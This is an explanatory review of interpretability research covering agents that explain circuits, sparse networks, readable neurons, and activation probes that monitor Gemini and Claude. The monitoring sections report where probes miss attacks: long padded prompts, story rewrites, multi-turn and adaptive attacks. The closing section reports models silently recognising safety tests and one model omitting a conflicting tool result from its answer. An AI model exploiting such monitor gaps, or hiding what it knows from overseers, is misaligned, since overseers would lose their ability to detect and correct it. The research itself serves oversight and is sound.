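1. **Observe.** The agent recorded the layer's output for each letter. The output for x differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from one another by at most 0.07.
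2. **Hypothesise.** It proposed that the layer detects whether a token is x.
3. **Validate.** It replaced the layer's output at an x with the output at another letter, and then did the reverse. The circuit behaved almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, with effects of 0.97 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch.

The agent then classified the layer as an "indicator", a component that detects a property of a single token, which was correct.

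The attention head was harder. It attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages the layer's signals. For the tokens c, x, a, the signals are 0, 1 and 0, and their average is 1/3. In one run, the agent correctly said that the head computes the running fraction of x tokens, but wrongly added that it attends mostly to those tokens. A validation plan for this head was to replace its output with an average and check whether the effect varied with the fraction, but a head that favours x tokens could also pass that test.

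### What the scores mean

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the written descriptions, and the team kept the lower of the two grades for each. People who checked a sample of the grades mostly agreed with them.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
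| Quality of the component's description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent could score 64% on roles without running an experiment, by giving every component the most common role for its type. In this benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP layers are "mappers", which transform each token separately, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators", which summarise several positions, so the agent would be right on 104 of 163 components. The best score for roles was 79%, and Qwen's 67% was barely better than this baseline.

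The best task score, 83%, is also weak evidence about how well agents understand circuits. The agent sees examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and is told to trust them over the mechanism it has found if the two conflict, so it can get the task right while misunderstanding the circuit. Description quality measures explanation most directly, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

The three stronger models were good at forming hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, each model's own observations fully supported its hypothesis in 16 cases. The models had more trouble testing their hypotheses. Human reviewers scored the validation plans from 0 to 2, giving GPT-5.4's plans 1.71, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24, although the reviewers agreed with one another only moderately on this measure. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but nearly half its code failed. Common errors included lists of numbers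 with the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the text.

Coding mistakes are probably the easier problem. Better tools would prevent some of them, and models newer than these four may make fewer. Experiments that fail to distinguish between two plausible explanations are more worrying, because the agent moves on when the code runs and the result looks positive.

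Khan and colleagues also tried removing the validation stage. Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 69%, and GPT-5.4's from 63% to 60%, so most of the score comes from the first guess.

An agent without a fixed procedure may skip validation. The team gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HYVE's procedure. It described the tasks as well as HYVE did, but it changed the network's internals in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

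### An addition circuit in a trained model

The 84 networks are artificial, so Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "*A*+*B*+*C*=". They gave the agent five attention heads that carry the numbers to the last position, and five later components. Four of the later components have almost no effect when removed, and the team included them to see whether the agent would notice.

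Three people rated each model's explanations of ten components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done best on the artificial tasks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activity was related to the answer. The test is small, but it shows that a good score on the benchmark may not carry over to a real model.

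Claude's work on one head shows what an agent can add to a pruning script. The head attends mainly to the third number, so Claude guessed that it was the main carrier of that number. Claude rejected the guess when switching the head off did not reduce accuracy. It then hypothesized that the head was a backup for two others. It switched all three off together, and accuracy fell well below its level with only the other two off. In the team's own tests, switching off the other two reduced accuracy from 100% to 41%, and switching off the backup as well reduced it to 12%. A program that tests each component separately would probably have discarded this head.

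The agent still depended on people. Researchers, including one of HYVE's developers, had found the circuit in earlier work. To grade the agent's answers, Khan and colleagues worked out each component's role by hand, using 99 prompts and several kinds of intervention.

### Time and money per circuit

| System | What it produces | Computing or money stated | Expert time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, as run by Khadka | A list of connections | 3,400 to 19,900 model runs per behaviour | None |
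| MechRL (Khadka) | A list of connections | About 2,500 model runs per behaviour, after 600,000 for training | None |
| S3martCirc (Zheng and colleagues) | A list of components with one of two roles | No cost per circuit in the main text; a 48-hour limit on each run | None |
| Automatic grouping (Patel and colleagues) | Named groups of features | $0.05 to $0.60 per graph | One to two hours for the manual version |
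| HYVE (Khan and colleagues) | A description of each component and the task | $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit | None |

HYVE cost $0.40 per circuit when run by Gemini, $0.92 by GPT-5.4 and $1.76 by Claude. Khan and colleagues ran Qwen on their own hardware, where all 84 circuits took the equivalent of about 10 hours on one graphics processor. They don't say how long the other runs took, or how much time people spent preparing the circuits and checking the results.

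At $1.76 each, explaining a million circuits would cost $1.76 million, whereas one person would need about 1,500 years to do the work. Even if circuits in a large model cost a hundred times as much to explain, a large AI company could afford the $176 million. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, provided the explanations are right.

### From two components to hundreds

Few mistakes can accumulate in a circuit with two components. If an agent explains each component correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it explains all *n* components of a circuit correctly with probability *pⁿ*. Claude got eight out of ten fully right on the Llama circuit, so 80% is a reasonable starting value for *p*. The table compares this rate with that of a much better agent.

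| Components in the circuit | All correct at 80% each | All correct at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the benchmark's average) | 64% | 98% |
| 10 (the Llama circuit) | 11% | 90% |
| 26 (the GPT-2 name circuit) | 0.3% | 77% |
| 200 (a large pruned graph) | Practically zero | 13% |

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. HYVE gives the agent its conclusions about earlier components, so a correct explanation can help with the next one and a wrong one can mislead it. A map with a few mistakes may also be useful. But an agent that is good enough for the benchmark could be far from good enough for a circuit with hundreds of parts, and the benchmark would not show this.

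Interactions multiply faster than components. The backup head in Llama mattered most when two particular heads were also off. To find every such case by brute force, a program would have to test all groups of three:

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6

Ten components can form 120 groups of three, 26 can form 2,600, and 200 can form about 1.3 million. An agent can skip most of these groups if it has a good reason to suspect a particular one, as Claude did when it saw that the head attended to the same number as the other two. In a circuit where the components' roles are less obvious, it might have no such clue.

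With small circuits, HYVE also avoids having to choose which components to explain, because it starts with a complete list. In a large model, a localisation method would have to produce that list, and it might omit important components or include hundreds that don't matter. If the stages were combined, errors in one would carry into the next. None of these papers tests a system that goes from an unfamiliar behaviour in a large model to a validated explanation.

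Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants for now. An agent would propose roles and run experiments, and a person would review the results, including those from failed experiments. Expert time per circuit would then depend mostly on how long the review takes, which they did not measure.

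## The view that networks are, or can be made, easier to read

An agent or a person is more likely to explain a circuit correctly if it has few parts and each part does one job. Some researchers therefore train networks in ways that force their circuits to be this simple. Others think ordinary networks are more readable than the field believed, and that researchers used poor tools or gave up on neurons too soon. The circuits found in specially trained networks are better tested, but those networks are small. Researchers who study ordinary networks have worked on much larger models, but so far they have less evidence that their explanations are right.

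### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and the network can spread one concept over many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, which left few connections between neurons. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

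After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a table held the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and the limit were two weights, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. Training starts with every weight in use, and the limit tightens gradually. The software continues to compute updates for the weights at zero, so a lost connection can return if its weight grows large enough.

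With so few connections, a neuron can read from or write to only a few channels (individual numbers) of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so the model tends to keep each concept in one or a few channels.

### Cutting out the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads in the GPT-2 name circuit. Each node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

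The search gives each node a number *τ*, which acts as a switch. If *x* is the node's activation and *x̄* is its average over the training text, the software replaces *x* with:

*s*(*τ*) × *x* + (1 − *s*(*τ*)) × *x̄*

Here *s*(*τ*) is 1 if *τ* is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a node that is switched off is held at its average. The software adjusts all the switches together to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the software uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is 0.15, which in the usual units (nats) corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

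The team ran the same search on a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. In the reverse test, the team deleted only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task fell sharply.

### Quotation marks and brackets

The clearest example is a circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find where the string opened and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single one more likely.

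The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the whole network, including those nine. Gao and colleagues think that is few enough for someone to work out the circuit from the weights without being told which task to look for. But some of the nodes are also active on other things in ordinary code.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel marks each opening bracket, and a head averages those marks over all the text so far. A later head treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. A reader can predict a weakness in this method without running the model. If a flat list opens one bracket in ten tokens, its average is 0.1. If a nested list opens two in 40, its average is only 0.05, so it looks flatter than the flat list.

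The full model does make this mistake, closing long nested lists with a single bracket, and so do dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model add a second bracket to a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Predictions like these, about new inputs, are the main use Sharkey and colleagues have in mind when they define understanding a network.

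The account of the bracket circuit is less complete than that of the quotation-mark circuit. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, but the description leaves out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. For a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, the team offers only a partial explanation. The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, so its figure of about a day per circuit comes from easy cases in models built to be interpretable.

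### What sparsity costs

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of weights can be placed among more possible connections. This is the main reason to think the method could be extended. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large commercial models have billions or trillions.

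Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse model of similar ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better software could reduce this, but the team expects sparse models will never be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to use the method to explain all of an existing one.

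They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. If large and small networks solve problems in similar ways, researchers would know what to look for in the large ones. The bracket mistake is a little evidence for this, since it appeared in both sparse and dense models.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines sparse models at the finer level of single weights. It covers one of OpenAI's sparse coding models and a pair of models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. The same was not true of the dense models, which included Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. This strengthens the case that sparsity makes networks easier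 to read, although the models tested are small.

### Bridges to existing models

The method would be far more useful if a sparse model could explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention and MLP layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, Gao and colleagues also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids predicted much the same text as the dense model.

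A researcher can then change a readable channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, a four-layer dense model was given a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The team set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark and applied the translated change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

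In the other test, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". Changing the relevant channel made a colon more likely after "return True", though the effect was weaker. These edits show that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses at those points, but not that the two models compute the rest of the answer the same way.

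Training a full bridge to a frontier model would take too much computing to be practical. The team proposes training one only on a narrow kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take less computing but would not explain the whole model.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger goal of understanding how a network works, even though this takes so much work that probes and other simple methods look like a better use of effort. It compares the problem to debugging software. A programmer can look for a bug by adding lines that print a few values, but each run gives only a small clue. A debugger shows the state of the whole program, so the programmer may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks an equivalent for neural networks would matter most when a model's behaviour fits more than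 one explanation, such as when the model might be behaving well only to hide its real aims.

His second argument is that if nobody knows why a safety method works, it could stop working without warning when the models change. Researchers who do know why would have some chance of foreseeing the failure. He suggests a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a realistic next target, and expects researchers to learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2. He also admits that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available.

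One commenter on the post replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter still wanted such research to continue as one part of a portfolio. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that developers who optimise a model against a simple warning signal reward it for hiding whatever triggers the signal, while developers who understood the cause could correct it directly.

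### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Anthropic's circuit tracing needs a transcoder because researchers had come to think neurons were poor units for a circuit. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

The size of a circuit depends partly on where researchers measure it. An MLP layer first computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them into a shorter list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used that shorter list. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

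The other was the method for scoring each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two inputs, and it needed ten backward passes in these experiments. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs one. RelP fixes the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the calculation at their values from the actual run, which makes the rest linear. It then scores each neuron by multiplying the gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between the two inputs. Attribution patching uses the same product but takes the gradient from the original, nonlinear calculation.

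They tested both methods on whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". Harder sentences put a second noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the team picked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. If *m* is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, then:

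faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit on − *m* with everything off) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with everything off)

For example, if the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything switched off (fixed at an average value) and 3.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. The team also switched off only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

With RelP, circuits needed about 200 neurons to get nearly perfect scores on both tests, which made them about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. The finding also held without matched pairs of sentences, which is useful for studying unfamiliar behaviour, where a researcher may not know which pairs to write.

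The team then repeated Anthropic's study of questions like the Dallas one, using the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

The most obvious advantage of using neurons is avoiding the thousands of hours of chip time needed to train a transcoder for a model of about this size. Because neurons are part of the model itself, a graph of them also doesn't need error nodes, which represent what a transcoder fails to reproduce and often stop a trace. Researchers could follow the same neurons as a model trains, without the extra computing that learned features require.

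An expert still has to explain the 200 neurons, though, and a method that fixes the attention patterns can't explain those patterns. Even a short list of neurons may be hard to interpret, since each neuron might have several unrelated meanings.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks most neurons have one main meaning. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata had earlier helped to establish the opposite view. He co-wrote a 2020 paper that used a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a textbook example of unrelated concepts sharing one neuron.

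Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in images of both cats and cars. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. So he disagrees with the older account mostly about why cats and cars share a neuron.

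His general explanation is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. Another neuron was active on "pr", some strings of encoded text and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found the same "pr" pattern in both.

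Superposition instead predicts that a network short of neurons will combine concepts that rarely appear together, because they will seldom interfere. Such concepts will usually be unrelated, so a researcher could not follow a chain of small steps from one meaning to the next, as they could with "iy", and would have to discover each one separately.

Cammarata thinks superposition is rare enough for researchers to ignore when they study neurons, but there is good evidence for it elsewhere in language models. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that three MIT researchers examined the output layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each token has its own direction, and there are far more tokens than dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly. The overlap shrinks in proportion as models get wider. These directions are not neurons,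 so both claims could be right. A model might represent tokens with overlapping directions while most of its MLP neurons each have one main function.

### Counting readable neurons

Three figures dominate the discussion of the essay, and each measures something different.

| Model | Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpreted, out of 307,200 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
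| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron "poles" with one main job | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes to about 5,200 neurons and the 2026 sample to about 350. In the 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote the explanations (Willison, 2023), so the result depended partly on how well GPT-4 could explain neurons. For the 2026 figure, Cammarata used modern AI tools and asked whether a neuron has one main meaning, which allows for side meanings. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and a different question. To separate the two effects, someone would have to judge both sets of explanations by the same standard. Mowshowitz gives a similar warning about comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

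The Qwen figure counts poles, presumably the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output taken separately. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two sides of a neuron are independent, both sides have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may differ. Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

He describes this audit as preliminary but reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. A companion paper is supposed to give the technical details, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* covered the essay. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that Cammarata calls his theory a working hypothesis and separates observation from speculation.

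If he is right, researchers would do more of the work up front, labelling a model's neurons once so that every later circuit in that model could use the same labels. At an invented rate of one minute per neuron, labelling all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years for one person. Cammarata also expects the work to speed up, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing. He suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than picking out one fuzzy concept such as deception.

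### Objections to the essay

Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment. One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes said that interpretability researchers, including Gao, were calmer. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but said it was "not a significant update to the big picture ...", IBTimes UK reports.

People can usually find something in common among a set of images, so an explanation fitted to them afterwards is weak evidence. The V-shape explanation is stronger because it also implies that certain images, such as a snail's shell, should leave the neuron inactive. A harder test would be to write down the explanation first and use it to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs. Researchers have good reason to insist on this test, given earlier mistakes such as those with the BERT neuron and Anthropic's addition features.

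Nanda also thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata partly answers this in the essay, arguing that researchers should count a neuron's two or three grouped meanings as one because the network represents them similarly. This is a reasonable way to describe what the network has learned, but anyone who wants to predict when the neuron will be active still has to know all the meanings. A looser definition raises the score without making that prediction easier.

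Nanda's most serious objection is that understanding much of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The labels "pointed objects" and "socks" would both be correct, but no one could detect the plan from them. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata hopes that each explanation constrains the others, which might reduce the number of combinations worth checking but wouldn't provide the guarantee Nanda wants.

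A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, which determine what the network does with their signals. In OpenAI's sparse models, a researcher can read many of the connections one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* suggests that this fails in dense models, where the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. The neurons in a dense network could therefore be readable even if its connections are not. Pythia-70m is tiny, however, and Cammarata believes that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Their connections may be easier to read too, but the published figures from his audits cover only neurons.

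Not everyone at Goodfire expects neurons to be enough. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need several tools. He considers MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects attention to need a separate method that breaks the weights into simpler parts.

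## The view that live monitoring does not need circuits

A monitor usually checks for one narrow thing, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Some researchers argue that a model's activations often contain the information needed for this, and that a probe, a small classifier, can read it without anyone knowing how the model computed it. If so, the hours that people or agents spend on each circuit matter little for monitoring. Google runs probes on its public Gemini models, and Anthropic has tested them on a month of real traffic. Probes take little compute and are fairly accurate when researchers can say in advance what they are looking for. They do worse on some attacks unlike their training examples, and they don't explain the model's behaviour.

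### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers label a set of prompts, for example with 1 for requests to attack a computer system and 0 for everything else. The model reads each prompt once, and software records the activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w*, then adds up the results and a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

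A fixed formula turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and higher scores move towards 100%. Training changes the probe's weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, while the model stays the same. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and a constant of −0.5. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

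A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the average. The operator then sets a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users.

A layer of a large model might have 8,000 activations, so scoring one token with a linear probe takes 8,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or 16,000 operations. The model performs roughly two operations per token for each active parameter (a parameter it uses for that token). With 70 billion active parameters, that is 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine million times as many as the probe. If the model takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token, the probe's arithmetic would take about two nanoseconds at the same rate. The real delay is longer because starting a calculation on the chip and moving the result also take time, but the arithmetic is negligible.

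Even a probe that reads every layer takes little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, would need about 8 billion.

A complete attribution graph for a 50-token prompt would take about 5,000 backward passes to explain a single token of the answer, because each position has about a hundred active features and each feature needs its own pass. A probe needs no extra passes because it uses activations the model has already computed.

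### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes built for a public product. Neel Nanda, who moved his team away from complete reverse engineering, is a co-author. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and people defending computer systems ask similar questions, which also resemble ordinary coding requests.

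The main difficulty was prompt length. The team trained its probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts it had padded with code to as many as a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, which is what a harmless prompt would score.

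The team's solution was to look for the most suspicious passage. The probe it selected for further tests computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This method also has a drawback, since a longer text contains more innocent passages that might score highly. One design that kept the highest single-token scores flagged 44% of long innocent prompts.

The table compares the simple linear probe and the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to act as a classifier.

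| Error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent short coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Innocent long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
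| Attacks using published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did about as well as the language model on most of these tests and better on some, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed twice as many of the attacks disguised as stories. The team combined all the errors into one error score, in which flagging ordinary users counts most. Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. According to the paper's text, another probe beat all the language models, but its score in the results table is 2.50%, slightly worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

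Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a million short coding requests include 100 attacks. At the rates in the table, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag about 7,000 innocent requests. If an operator refused every flagged request, only one refusal in 78 would stop an attack.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's result alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases to Flash. With about 8% of requests sent to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The team estimates that such a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

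The team also trained a probe directly on long prompts. It performed about as well, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The team then had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests variations of a program, search for new probe designs. One performed about as well as the team's own best designs, so people may not need to spend much time designing probes either.

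These findings informed the probes Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, though, and the team says its methods do little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the monitor.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

The Gemini probes in the paper check only the prompt. Anthropic's system also reads the reply as the model writes it, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reading the reply this way makes the probe harder to train, because each label applies to a whole conversation but the probe has to give a score at every token.

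Two conversations might begin with the same harmless questions before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening at about 50%, since one of the two ends badly. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most of the training weight to tokens that the probe already scored as harmful, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and react when the harmful part begins. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token would not stop a reply.

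In the full system, a probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%.

Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It needed 3.5% as much extra computing as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic had reported that its first classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the previous generation added a similar amount, the new system adds a little under 1%.

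People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight target questions. The same number of attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses at the previous generation's rate, and about 1.7 at the rate for a two-stage system without probes. The test suggests that Anthropic cut the system's compute use about eightfold without making it noticeably weaker. It does not show that probes made the system safer than the two-stage version, because the difference between one weakness and 1.7 could easily be luck.

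On its own, the probe did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 at catching roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to get round the safeguards. The people who made these attempts had no other attempts in the training data. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is probably why they worked better together than two classifiers did.

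### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a more open-ended tool, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The autoencoder turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for.

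It consists of two language models. The verbaliser has the same design as the model under study. It takes an activation *h* in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error:

error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The original activation is harder to recover from a description that leaves out important information, so the verbaliser learns to include that information. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

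This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The team therefore first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text, then tested the results in several ways.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and was about to write a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They converted the old and new versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse", "house" or a word that rhymes with them. The descriptions had therefore captured something that affected the output, though not the whole plan.

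In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code-running tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. Circuit tracing was then used to test this hypothesis. The resulting attribution graph supported it, and also showed that the tool's result had influenced the model less strongly than its own answer had.

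The team wanted to know whether models recognise safety tests without saying so. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. The share of conversations counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the share. But on a test about blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage.

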